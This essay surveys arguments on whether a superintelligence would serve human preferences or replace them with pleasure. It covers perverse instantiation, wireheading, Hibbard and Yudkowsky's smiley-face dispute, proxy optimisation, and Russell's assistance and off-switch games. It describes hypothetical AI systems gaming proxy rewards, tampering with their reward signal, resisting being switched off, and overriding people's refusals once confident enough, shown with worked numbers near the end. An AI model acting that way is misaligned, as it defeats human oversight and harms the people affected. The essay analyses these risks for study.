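# Would a Superintelligence Serve Human Preferences or Replace Them with Simple Pleasure?

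## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a machine that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a machine would bring about the things people value or give them something easier to produce, such as permanent pleasure. If its builders gave it the goal of making people happy, it could cure diseases, end poverty and free people's time for friends and for work they enjoy. It could also put an electrode into everyone's brain and stimulate the tissue that produces pleasure. Psychologists usually measure happiness through self-reports and questionnaires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry. Both courses would raise the score on such a measure, and the electrode might raise it faster.

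Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "perverse instantiation" for a failure in which a machine achieves the goal as its programmers wrote it, but in a way they would have ruled out had they thought of it. The philosopher John Danaher goes through Bostrom's examples in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A machine told to make people smile could paralyse their faces into grins, which is quicker than telling the jokes its programmers had in mind. If the programmers forbid interference with the facial muscles, the machine can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it can implant electrodes in people's pleasure centres and leave them in a permanent "bliss loop". Danaher adds that critics such as Richard Loosemore think the story assumes a style of AI that engineers need not adopt.

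The story also assumes a very powerful AI. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it was good only at chess. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to quickly develop fine-grained control of human mood, emotion and motivation, among other technologies. Without something like that, the electrode would remain a laboratory curiosity. He also warns of a "false utopia", a state of affairs that people might now judge desirable but in which they would have permanently lost things essential to human flourishing.

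### Preferences and their stand-ins

A preference is what a person wants to be the case, and people want many things that they will never experience. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives the usual rule that an event fulfils a desire by occurring, whether or not the person feels anything. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, imagines a parent in exile who wants to have brought up his children well. Their lives go badly, partly through his mistakes, and he never finds out. His preference is unfulfilled although nothing in his experience has changed. Stimulating his brain with an electrode would make him feel better but would not fulfil the preference.

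Preferences can also rest on ignorance. Heathwood imagines wanting a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. His reflective preference, meaning what he would want if he were well informed and had thought carefully, is presumably not to eat the pie. A machine that aimed to satisfy reflective preferences would therefore sometimes withhold what people ask for. It could also give people things they do not want. The philosopher James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, observed that he might love caviar if he were better educated, but that giving it to him as he actually is would not benefit him.

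A person's revealed preferences are the ones their behaviour shows. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates these from instructions, intentions, ideal preferences, interests and values, any of which an AI system might follow. Revealed preferences are easy to collect, since every click records one, but people click on many things that don't benefit them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not a sufficient guide.

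Engineers rely on such records because programming languages have no term for "happiness". Bostrom points out that any definition has to end in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. So engineers pick a proxy, such as smiles, approval ratings or points, to stand in for something harder to measure. Gabriel gives the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game in which developers trained a system to maximise its score. The system steered in circles, collecting points indefinitely, and never finished the race. A proxy can track the real goal quite well under ordinary conditions and still diverge from it when a capable system maximises the proxy.

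For a learning machine, the proxy is a reward signal, the number that engineers train the machine to increase. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use a toy world in which a simulated agent pushes objects around a grid. At each step, its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there, so three diamonds and one rock give a reward of 2. They distinguish the observed reward, which the agent actually receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task its designers had in mind.

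The word "reward" can wrongly suggest that the machine feels pleasure. Gabriel quotes the standard textbook of the field, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who suggest that in a biological system rewards are "analogous to the experiences of pleasure or pain". The comparison is harmless as a teaching aid, but a reward, such as the 2 in the diamond world, is only a number, and nothing in the definition of a reward signal requires the machine to feel anything.

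### Two meanings of wireheading

The word "wireheading" rests on the same analogy, and writers on this subject use it for two different events. Wireheading a person means producing pleasure directly in the brain, without the events that normally cause it. The term goes back to experiments in which rats pressed a lever or button to stimulate their own brains. A machine wireheads when it interferes with the process that produces its reward signal. AISafety.info's *What is wireheading* gives both senses and includes heroin as an alternative to electrodes in the human case. Everitt and colleagues call the machine's version reward tampering, which is the clearer name.

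Stuart Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* (2019) defines machine wireheading as manipulating a narrow channel that is supposed to measure the goal, instead of moving towards the goal. His example is a weather-controlling AI whose task is to raise air pressure. The AI is wireheading if it rewrites its own reward counter, seizes the world's barometers and sets them all to a record high, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. If it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the result is a catastrophe, but Armstrong does not count this as a central case of wireheading because the pressure really has gone up.

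Confusing the two meanings makes it easy to argue, wrongly, that because machines trained on reward will seize their reward, humanity will end up in bliss. A machine that has fixed its own signal at the maximum has no further reason to make anyone happy. It might simply stop acting, which AISafety.info considers a possibly benign result, or it might work to prevent anyone from switching the signal off. In Danaher's account, Bostrom describes the machine taking over every available resource for that purpose. None of these outcomes gives people any pleasure. A machine that wireheads people, by contrast, is still pursuing a goal about people, however badly its builders stated that goal.

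Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, argue that the remedies also differ: a badly specified reward calls for a better specification, whereas tampering calls for a design in which the system cannot control its own reward signal. Studies of rats and patients with electrodes in their brains are evidence about brains, and they do not establish what software will do with a reward counter.

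The two events can still occur together. If a machine's reward depends on how people feel or on what they report, changing their feelings is one way to increase the reward. Everitt and colleagues mention computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' moods to collect more "likes", and they would class this as tampering if it is true. Even then, the users' pleasure would be a means to a higher reward, and an easier means would make it unnecessary.

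### How present systems learn from human ratings

The possibility matters because developers train today's AI systems on what people report. Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so developers often learn them from human feedback. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model that has already learned to continue text produces several answers to the same request, and human raters say which they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores a new answer by predicting how raters would judge it. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, and others use an AI system to supply the ratings.

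Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) note in *Positive Alignment* that the mechanism is not tied to any particular value system and will learn whatever the raters favour. The reward is also several steps away from anything that people care about. It is a prediction of a rating, which is itself a proxy for what the rater wants, usually given after a quick look at two pieces of text. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) add a further step in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so even a perfectly recorded preference is a proxy for the values behind it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists the opposite view, that preferences adequately represent human values, as one of three assumptions behind the dominant practice. The other two are that rationality means maximising preference satisfaction and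 that fitting a model to preference data is a sound way to make it safe.

In May 2026 Laukkonen and colleagues, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. They also wrote that the models follow instructions more reliably than earlier ones but can still flatter users and state falsehoods with confidence. These faults are evidence that none of the models is a superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, since his definition requires general wisdom. Any conclusion about a superintelligence drawn from these models is an extrapolation.

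### Three accounts of what is good for a person

Armstrong remarks that wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder", because it depends on what the real goal was. The electrode in the opening case is wireheading if the builders wanted people to have good lives and saw pleasure only as a sign of them, because the machine has then produced pleasure without the good lives. It is not wireheading if pleasure was the whole goal, since the machine has achieved that.

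Since Parfit, philosophers have usually sorted theories of what is good for a person into three kinds. Hedonism is the view that only pleasure and the absence of pain are good for a person in themselves. According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. According to objective list theories, several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

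An example that John Rawls made famous in 1971, extended here with two alternatives, shows how the three theories disagree. A brilliant mathematician, fully informed about her options, wants above all to count the blades of grass on the lawns of Harvard. She could instead do important mathematics or take a harmless drug that would keep her in steady delight, but she wants neither. Suppose too that she gets little enjoyment from counting and not much more from mathematics. A hedonist will say that the drug is best for her. A desire theorist will say that she should count grass, since she wants to do so knowing what she is giving up, which makes the preference a reflective one. Most people who favour an objective list will say that she should do mathematics, for the knowledge and the achievement. A machine that worked perfectly would therefore give her a different life depending on which theory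 it was built on.

No experiment will settle which of them has served her. Parfit thinks that such cases cast doubt on desire theories. Heathwood describes how defenders of these theories can reply that she is no worse off for wanting something unconventional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the case as "bedrock", a point at which people just report different judgements. A parallel test for hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experiences they choose while they float in a tank.

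The name "hedonism" also covers theories that conflict. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. If the more pleasant state is always better, euphoria would have been better for him. But Parfit describes a version of hedonism on which the torment was better for Freud because he preferred it. A builder who told a machine to maximise pleasure would have to choose between these versions, since they differ on whether the machine should give Freud painkillers.

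Serving a person's preferences is also different from doing the person good. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal, and strongly wanting him to recover. Years later, the stranger recovers without Parfit seeing it. Parfit's preference has been satisfied, but he finds it implausible that this has made his own life go any better. A machine that served Parfit's preferences would have reason to cure the stranger because Parfit wanted him to recover, while a machine concerned only with Parfit's well-being might not.

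### The views and where they part

Writers hold four main views. Some expect a powerful machine to replace what people value with something simpler. Others think engineers could build one that serves people's preferences faithfully. Consistent hedonists reply that lasting pleasure would be the right outcome, whatever people now prefer. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a "post-instrumental" world, where human effort is not needed for any practical purpose, and treats pleasure as one layer of a good life there. The disagreements depend on five questions. Do people value anything besides pleasure? Can strong pleasure or craving, like that produced in brain-stimulation experiments, override what people want? Does a machine trained on reward pursue the reward itself? What do systems trained on human approval do for the people who use them? And which preferences count when the system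 can change them?

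## The view that a powerful optimizer would replace what people value with something simpler

People who expect a powerful optimizer to replace what humans value usually start from a well-meant goal. The one they have argued over longest comes from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected Isaac Asimov's idea of controlling robots by laws, because laws are ambiguous and a clever enough machine would search them for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead, above all love for all humans. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had just done and unhappiness discouraged it.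 Hibbard himself saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he took as his model a mother who values each child and attends to the one in need.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that such a machine might cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In *Magical Categories*, he bases this on the number of ways a program could classify images. A black-and-white image with 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, and the number of ways to sort them into "smile" and "not a smile" is 2 raised to that number. With only two pixels, there are four possible images and sixteen ways to sort them. If a trainer labels three of the four images, two ways remain, which differ only on the last image. Likewise, photographs of smiling people, cats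 and boats alone don't determine how a program will classify a molecular smiley face. That also depends on the program's built-in bias toward some rules over others, which may not match what the trainer had in mind.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story that he admits may not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photos of forest with camouflaged tanks and 50 photos of forest without them. It then classified another 100 photos perfectly, but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photos. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

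### Hibbard's defence

In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard objected that the smiley-face story contradicts itself because it requires a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky replied by email in June 2006 that a superintelligence could tell them apart. But seeing that two pictures differ isn't enough to determine whether both count as smiles, and that can't be settled from the pictures alone. The army could have used the same photos to train a detector of cloudy weather, in which case a network that detected tanks would have been the one that seemed mistaken.

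Hibbard replied three days later that people face the same problem and manage well enough. They depend on agreeing with one another about what a word covers, and they agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human being. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if its reward depended on agreeing with them. By then he had dropped the idea of fixing the machine's recognition of happiness in advance, and he said he would intervene if someone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 article. His 2004 design, which he had quoted to Yudkowsky earlier that month, used two learning processes. The first would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with it. The second would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for the happiness that the first process recognised.

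Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the old design and the new one. A powerful machine could manufacture agreement too, for example with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" He also thought correction would come too late. While the machine was weak, it couldn't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody would teach it that they don't count. Once it could make them, the artificial smiles would vastly outnumber its programmers' frowns.

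Hibbard was right that a competent learner can pick up the ordinary use of a word. Current language models can explain why a molecular smiley face is not a happy person. But human consensus is weakest in new cases, where a superintelligence would need it most. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support was publicly disputed. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, however carefully labelled, would not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, a question people had to argue about when the case arose.

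Even a machine that understood smiles perfectly could wire living people's faces into permanent ones, so that understanding would not fix the 2001 proposal either. A better test for happiness would not fix it if a drug could make people pass the test, a possibility Yudkowsky raised in 2003 with an imaginary drug called "euphoride". Hibbard replied at the time that an intelligent mind would come to connect happiness with family life, freedom and a meaningful vocation, and unhappiness with things such as drug addiction. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice and that it never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. But this comparison takes for granted that the machine would care about people as Hibbard already cared about his wife, and engineers would have to produce that kind of caring.

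### Why patches fail

Bostrom's examples of perverse instantiation have the same structure. If the programmers forbid the machine to interfere with facial muscles but leave its goal unchanged, it produces smiles by the next easiest method, acting on the brain. Changing the goal from smiles to happiness gets closer to what the programmers want, but it also allows a method they had not considered, stimulating the brain with electrodes. According to Danaher's IEET essay, Bostrom regards these cases as a tiny sample of what could go wrong and thinks people may be unable to imagine some of the others. If so, even careful programmers could not list every prohibition they need.

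*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, also points out that this failure can happen only if someone has first built an exceptionally competent agent, and that humanity would not get a second try. A weak machine with the same goal would tell a few bad jokes, and its programmers would adjust it.

Replacing the slogan with a respectable moral theory may not help. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine a "Golem Genie" that will enforce any consistent set of moral principles throughout the universe, exactly and forever. If it is told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience it can have. Writers on the subject use the word "hedonium" for matter arranged this way. If the goal is instead to minimise suffering, the genie painlessly kills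 everyone.

A superintelligence told to satisfy human desires might rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground. This possibility is a problem for the view that serving preferences is the obvious alternative to maximising pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons why rewiring people could be easier than building a utopia. One person's preferences can contradict each other, so that no world satisfies them all. Different people's preferences can also conflict, as when two players both want to win the same match. Both obstacles disappear if everybody wants only to lie on the ground. A goal of satisfying preferences therefore has to specify which preferences count and whether the machine may create new ones.

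Muehlhauser and Helm take people's revulsion at worlds full of pleasure as a sign that people value other things too. A hedonist can attribute the revulsion to unfamiliarity, and thought experiments alone will not settle who is right.

### Complexity and fragility

A more general argument, in Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value*, starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, achievement, adventure and novelty. People often defend one of these as a means to another, for example freedom as a means to happiness. If a machine can make only small changes to the world, the two goals may well coincide, because a little more freedom often makes people a little happier. But a powerful machine whose only goal is happiness would get more of it from a large number of brains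 set to maximum happiness, and would no longer need freedom as a means.

One part of Yudkowsky's general claim is that value is intrinsically complex, meaning that it consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. He imagines programmers trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. It first proposes a universe of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After several corrections it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more corrections, a person in a simulated world. The programmers then have to explain that relationships should be real, and after that what makes a relationship good. Each explanation adds something the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

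On this view, value is also incompressible, meaning that no short principle captures it. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. The first million digits of pi look complicated but have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. Human values might likewise be a long list of goods that follows from one principle, as hedonists think. Yudkowsky answers with a counting argument: fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be shortened to 990 bytes. This is weak evidence, because it concerns random strings, and evolution and culture did not produce human values at random. He concedes that nobody has a central demonstration that every short proposal must fail. The better support for incompressibility is the record of proposals that seemed adequate until somebody thought of a counterexample.

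He also uses the claim to explain why a machine's knowledge might generalize better than its values. Reasoning about facts has a fairly simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped human minds to find fruit and avoid snakes, and the same abilities were later enough to develop general relativity. If values have no comparable core, a machine that behaves well in three kinds of situation may behave badly in a fourth, even though its understanding of physics still applies there.

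Fragility is the further claim that a small omission can destroy most of the value. Suppose that an exact description of a good life takes 1,000 bytes and that a machine has 950 of them. It might achieve none of the value instead of 95 per cent, for example if the missing bytes specified that somebody must be conscious to experience the life. Yudkowsky's essay *Value Is Fragile* (2009) describes a subtler case, in which a mind shares almost all human values but has no taste for novelty. It could find the best possible experience, perhaps one full of love, beauty and discovery, and replay it forever. Most readers will probably feel that nearly everything has gone wrong. Someone who values only how each moment feels need not agree, since nobody in that world is bored.

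### Sugar and sucralose

In most of these examples, programmers write the goal down. Today's systems are trained instead, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument to cover trained systems in a 2025 book. They use an analogy with evolution, which AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains. Prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive. Natural selection gave them a liking for sweetness rather than a desire for calories as such, but in their surroundings both led to much the same meals. Their descendants gained control over their surroundings and invented sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value.

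Training an AI on human approval could similarly give it a drive that leads to approval only under the conditions of training. With more power, it might find that drugging people is the best way to make them express happiness. It might also have a stranger preference, satisfied by something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman AI's preferences to be odd and hard to foresee, and they expect the result to be human extinction. If they are right, permanent pleasure is only one of a great many possible replacements for what people value, and most of the others include no happy people.

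The analogy shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a drive towards another, but it is less clear how often AI training must do this. Natural selection could not test early humans with artificial sweeteners and then change the drive that failed. Developers can test a system under new conditions and retrain it, although they may miss the conditions that matter. Sucralose also serves something people care about, since they use it partly to avoid calories. But the AI corresponds to those people in the analogy, and humanity corresponds to evolution, so this gives little reassurance that an AI's inventions would serve what humans care about.

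### When an omission is ruinous

Even when people value many things, leaving one out of a machine's goal is not always disastrous. Suppose a machine has 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure, P, and accomplishment, A, and one unit of resources makes one unit of either. If its programmers include only pleasure in the goal, how much people lose depends on how the two goods combine.

| Pleasure | Accomplishment | Value if it is √(P × A) | Value if it is P + A |
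| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 60 | 40 | 49 | 100 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure (P) and another good (A), and true value is the square root of P times A. An even split is best and gives a value of 50. A machine that pursues only pleasure, but can shift just ten units towards it, lowers value by about one unit, which people may never notice. If it could shift everything, value would fall to zero, so good results from a weak machine are poor evidence about a strong one with the same goal. Extra resources don't help, because a thousand units spent on pleasure alone still give zero. Getting the weights wrong does much less harm than leaving a good out. A machine that maximised P^0.9 × A^0.1 would choose a 90 to 10 split, which gives a value of 30.

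If true value is pleasure plus accomplishment, and both take the same resources to produce, maximising pleasure alone loses nothing. If one unit of resources makes two units of pleasure but only one of accomplishment, then spending 100 units on pleasure gives 200, compared with 150 for an even split, so the replacement is the best use of the resources. If accomplishment takes fewer resources, leaving it out lowers the total, but the pleasure keeps its full value. The argument that the replacement would be ruinous therefore works only if no amount of pleasure can make up for a complete lack of accomplishment. That would be true if the two were multiplied, because zero accomplishment would make the total zero, but adding more values to a sum would not make it true.

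Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about many attributes of the world, but the machine's proxy includes only some of them. The person's utility and the proxy are both continuous, and each rises with every attribute it includes. All the attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. Under these conditions, a machine that reaches the proxy's optimum has pushed every omitted attribute to its lowest level, because any resources used for those attributes could have raised the proxy instead.

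How much the person loses depends, roughly, on whether ever larger gains in one attribute can keep compensating for ever larger losses in another. Such compensation is ruled out if, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that give the person at least that much is closed and bounded. Optimising an incomplete proxy can then push the person's utility below any given level, provided that the omitted attributes can fall low enough. If the condition fails, the loss stays limited in some cases.

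The sum P + A fails this test. Suppose accomplishment can become negative because the machine can tear down what people have built and use the materials. A world with 1,000 units of pleasure and −900 of accomplishment still has a value of 100. A formula that passes is −2^(−P/10) − 2^(−A/10), in which the harm from a shortage of either good doubles with every ten units lost. An even split of the 100 units gives about −0.06. Pleasure alone gives about −1 if accomplishment stops at zero, and about −1,024 if accomplishment can fall to −100 and free another 100 units for pleasure. In the square-root example, neither good can fall below zero, so people lose everything they might have had, but no more.

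For this result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that optimisation runs to the end and that nobody corrects the proxy along the way. They also show that people can do better by updating the proxy as the machine proceeds. Some critics would drop the assumption that the machine is a maximiser. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 12* cites Herbert Simon's observation that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. In the table, a machine that stopped at 60 units of pleasure and left the rest alone would do little damage. Bostrom replies that a limited goal may not produce limited behaviour. A machine that has made exactly ten paperclips could keep acquiring resources to become more certain of the count. This would happen only if the machine always treated a little more certainty as worth the effort, and engineers might be able to avoid building such a machine.

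William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at Forethought, reach a related conclusion without assuming a machine with a badly written goal. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), they argue that a future of abundance and freedom could still fall far short of the best one because of a single serious moral mistake, such as the mistreatment of digital minds. One of their models multiplies several factors to get the value of the future. If five factors each reach 80 per cent of their best level, for instance, the future has only about 33 per cent of its best possible value. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the target is narrow and extends the worry to futures that people design for themselves. It doesn't show that a powerful machine would miss the target by producing simple pleasure. Like the table, the argument also depends on multiplication or something similar, so people who think that goods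 add up have less reason to accept it.

### Knowing what people meant

A superintelligence would know that people who asked for happiness did not mean electrodes in their brains. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore bases an objection on this in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He considers a machine that decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip because its code equates dopamine with happiness. The machine understands people's protests and knows that fallible human programmers wrote its code, yet it treats its conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore calls this attitude, which would count as insanity in a person, the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argues that a machine that dismissed so much contrary evidence would make equally bad mistakes in the rest of its thinking, and so would never become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

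He also describes another design for a mind, in which a concept such as happiness depends on many weak constraints at once. No single line of code would define happiness, and a plan that violated thousands of the constraints would not count as a way of making people happy. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* similarly argues that if programmers can specify "make ten paperclips", they should also be able to specify "and leave the world otherwise as it was", because both instructions require the same ability to convey meaning.

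The usual reply is that a machine can know what people want without being motivated to provide it. In Bostrom's example, the machine knows what its programmers meant, but that knowledge does not change its goal, which is to make people smile. A contribution to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) traces this to Hume's law, the principle that facts alone do not imply what anyone should do. Even Steven Pinker, who thinks that fears of an AI takeover are misplaced, accepts the premise, writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Similarly, people who learn that their sweet tooth evolved to steer them towards calories do not feel obliged to give up calorie-free sweeteners such as sucralose.

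The reply refutes the claim that intelligence by itself would correct a bad goal. The machine with the dopamine drip may be right about all the facts, including that people hate the drip and that its programmers would be appalled, and still act on the goal it has. But the reply doesn't rule out Loosemore's proposal for a different design, because Hume's law doesn't prevent engineers from building a machine whose goal refers to what people meant, so that its understanding of them guides its actions. The remaining disagreement is about how hard that is to do, and in particular whether the machine understands people well enough when its goal takes shape.

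Training methods have changed since Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about this. In Hibbard's first proposal, a simple system learned to recognise happiness and a more intelligent machine then inherited the result. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone rates their answers, so they already have a detailed concept of happiness when developers begin to shape their behaviour, and developers no longer have to convey it through photographs of smiles. But training still rewards answers that raters like, and a system could learn to pursue their approval while understanding that approval is not what they ultimately want.

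In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) calls the problem solvable, "but not simply or trivially so". He recommends that a machine learn human values in detail and use them as the basis for further reflection.

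## The view that a superintelligence could serve people's preferences faithfully

Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, agrees that nobody can write down everything people want. Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)* describes a talk in which he imagined asking a robot to cure cancer. The robot might give everyone tumours to get as many chances as possible to find a treatment. Since programmers can't foresee every such plan, Russell proposes that engineers build a machine whose goal is to satisfy people's preferences and leave it to find out what those preferences are.

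In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell sets out three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and it ultimately learns about them from human behaviour, including what people say.

The word "only" in the first principle rules out self-preservation as a separate goal. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell compares the principle with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the third of which tells a robot to protect its own existence. Russell thinks a machine doesn't need that law, because it already has a reason to protect itself whenever people are better off with it in working order, and it should have no reason to do so otherwise.

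The second principle departs furthest from ordinary practice. Russell points out that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine may be uncertain about the state of the world, but mostly kept treating its objective as known. A machine that takes "make people happy" as its complete goal has no reason to ask whether they want electrodes in their brains, but a machine that is unsure what they want does, because the answer could change what it ought to do. Its uncertainty makes a difference only if it can learn more. Without further evidence, it would do just as well to pursue the average of the possible objectives.

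### The assistance game

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned the idea into a game between a person and a machine, now called an assistance game. The person's preferences are set at random before play begins. The person knows them, but the machine starts with only a probability for each possibility. At every step, both players see the state of the world, choose an action, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, so the machine does well only when the person does. The machine revises its estimate of those preferences as it watches the person act.

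Sharing a person's reward is different from copying the person's desires. Someone who makes coffee every morning evidently wants coffee. A machine that copied that desire would want coffee for itself, but a machine in an assistance game would bring the person a cup.

The person also has a reason to teach the machine what they prefer. In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the machine doesn't know. The person makes two items while the machine watches. The machine then makes either 50 of each item or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each item is worth 1. If the person makes two staples, the machine learns only that θ is below one half. It uses the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes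 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person instead gives up 0.02 and makes one of each, a machine that correctly infers that the two items are worth about the same makes 50 of each, which are worth 50.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a test in which a simulated person steered a robot around a grid while the robot tried to learn which areas the person valued. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot learned more when the person visited several good areas than when they went straight to the best one. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later found a much faster way to solve such games that did not require the person to be perfectly rational. Their solutions also included the person teaching the robot.

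Russell also finds that a machine uncertain about people's preferences will tend to leave alone the features of the world whose value it doesn't know, unlike the single-minded optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The present state of the world gives such a machine evidence of what people want, since they have already arranged much of it to suit themselves.

All of this assumes that the machine has the right goal and can do the calculations. The games are tiny compared with the problems a superintelligence would face, and the researchers supplied the list of possible preferences. The results also don't show how to give such a goal to a language model trained on examples and ratings.

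### Why the machine would ask

The same four researchers used this approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) to study whether a machine would let a person stop it. In the game, the machine has three choices about a possible action. It can take the action in a way that prevents the person from interfering. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. Or it can switch itself off.

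Suppose the action is to put someone into permanent bliss. The machine assigns a 90 per cent probability to the person valuing this at +10 and a 10 per cent probability to their valuing it at −20. Leaving things alone is worth 0 to them.

| What the machine does | If the person would value bliss (90%) | If the person would not (10%) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves things alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
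| Acts without asking | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Asks, and the person always answers correctly | +10 | 0 | 9 |
| Asks, and the person answers wrongly 20% of the time | +8 | −4 | 6.8 |

If the person always answers correctly, asking keeps the good outcome and removes the bad one, so it is worth 9 instead of 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that with a perfectly rational person, asking is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action might either help or harm. Even a machine 99 per cent sure the action would help would get 9.9 from asking and 9.7 from acting. The off-switch game is a counterexample to some writers' claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine will resist being switched off because it cannot achieve its goal once it is off. In this game, being switched off is sometimes the best way to achieve the goal.

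The result changes if people answer wrongly 20 per cent of the time. Asking is then worth 6.8 points, which is less than acting unasked. Of 100 such people, 90 would value bliss, but 18 of them would refuse it by mistake. The other ten would not value it, and eight of them would correctly refuse. If the machine overrode all 26 refusals, it would gain 180 points from the mistaken ones and lose 160 from the correct ones. By its own estimates, it should therefore ignore refusals, so it has no reason to ask.

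With these payoffs, the machine stops asking once the person's error rate passes about 18 per cent. If it is 99 per cent sure that the person would value bliss, it stops asking at an error rate of just over 2 per cent. The protection is therefore weakest when the machine is most confident, whether or not its confidence is justified. If it is certain that bliss would not be bad for the person, asking cannot improve on acting, and it will act without asking if it expects the person to make any mistakes.

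Sometimes a machine should override people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not let the toddler switch it off. Under the same mathematics, a machine that rated an adult's judgement as poor as the toddler's would have the same reason to override the adult's refusal of bliss.

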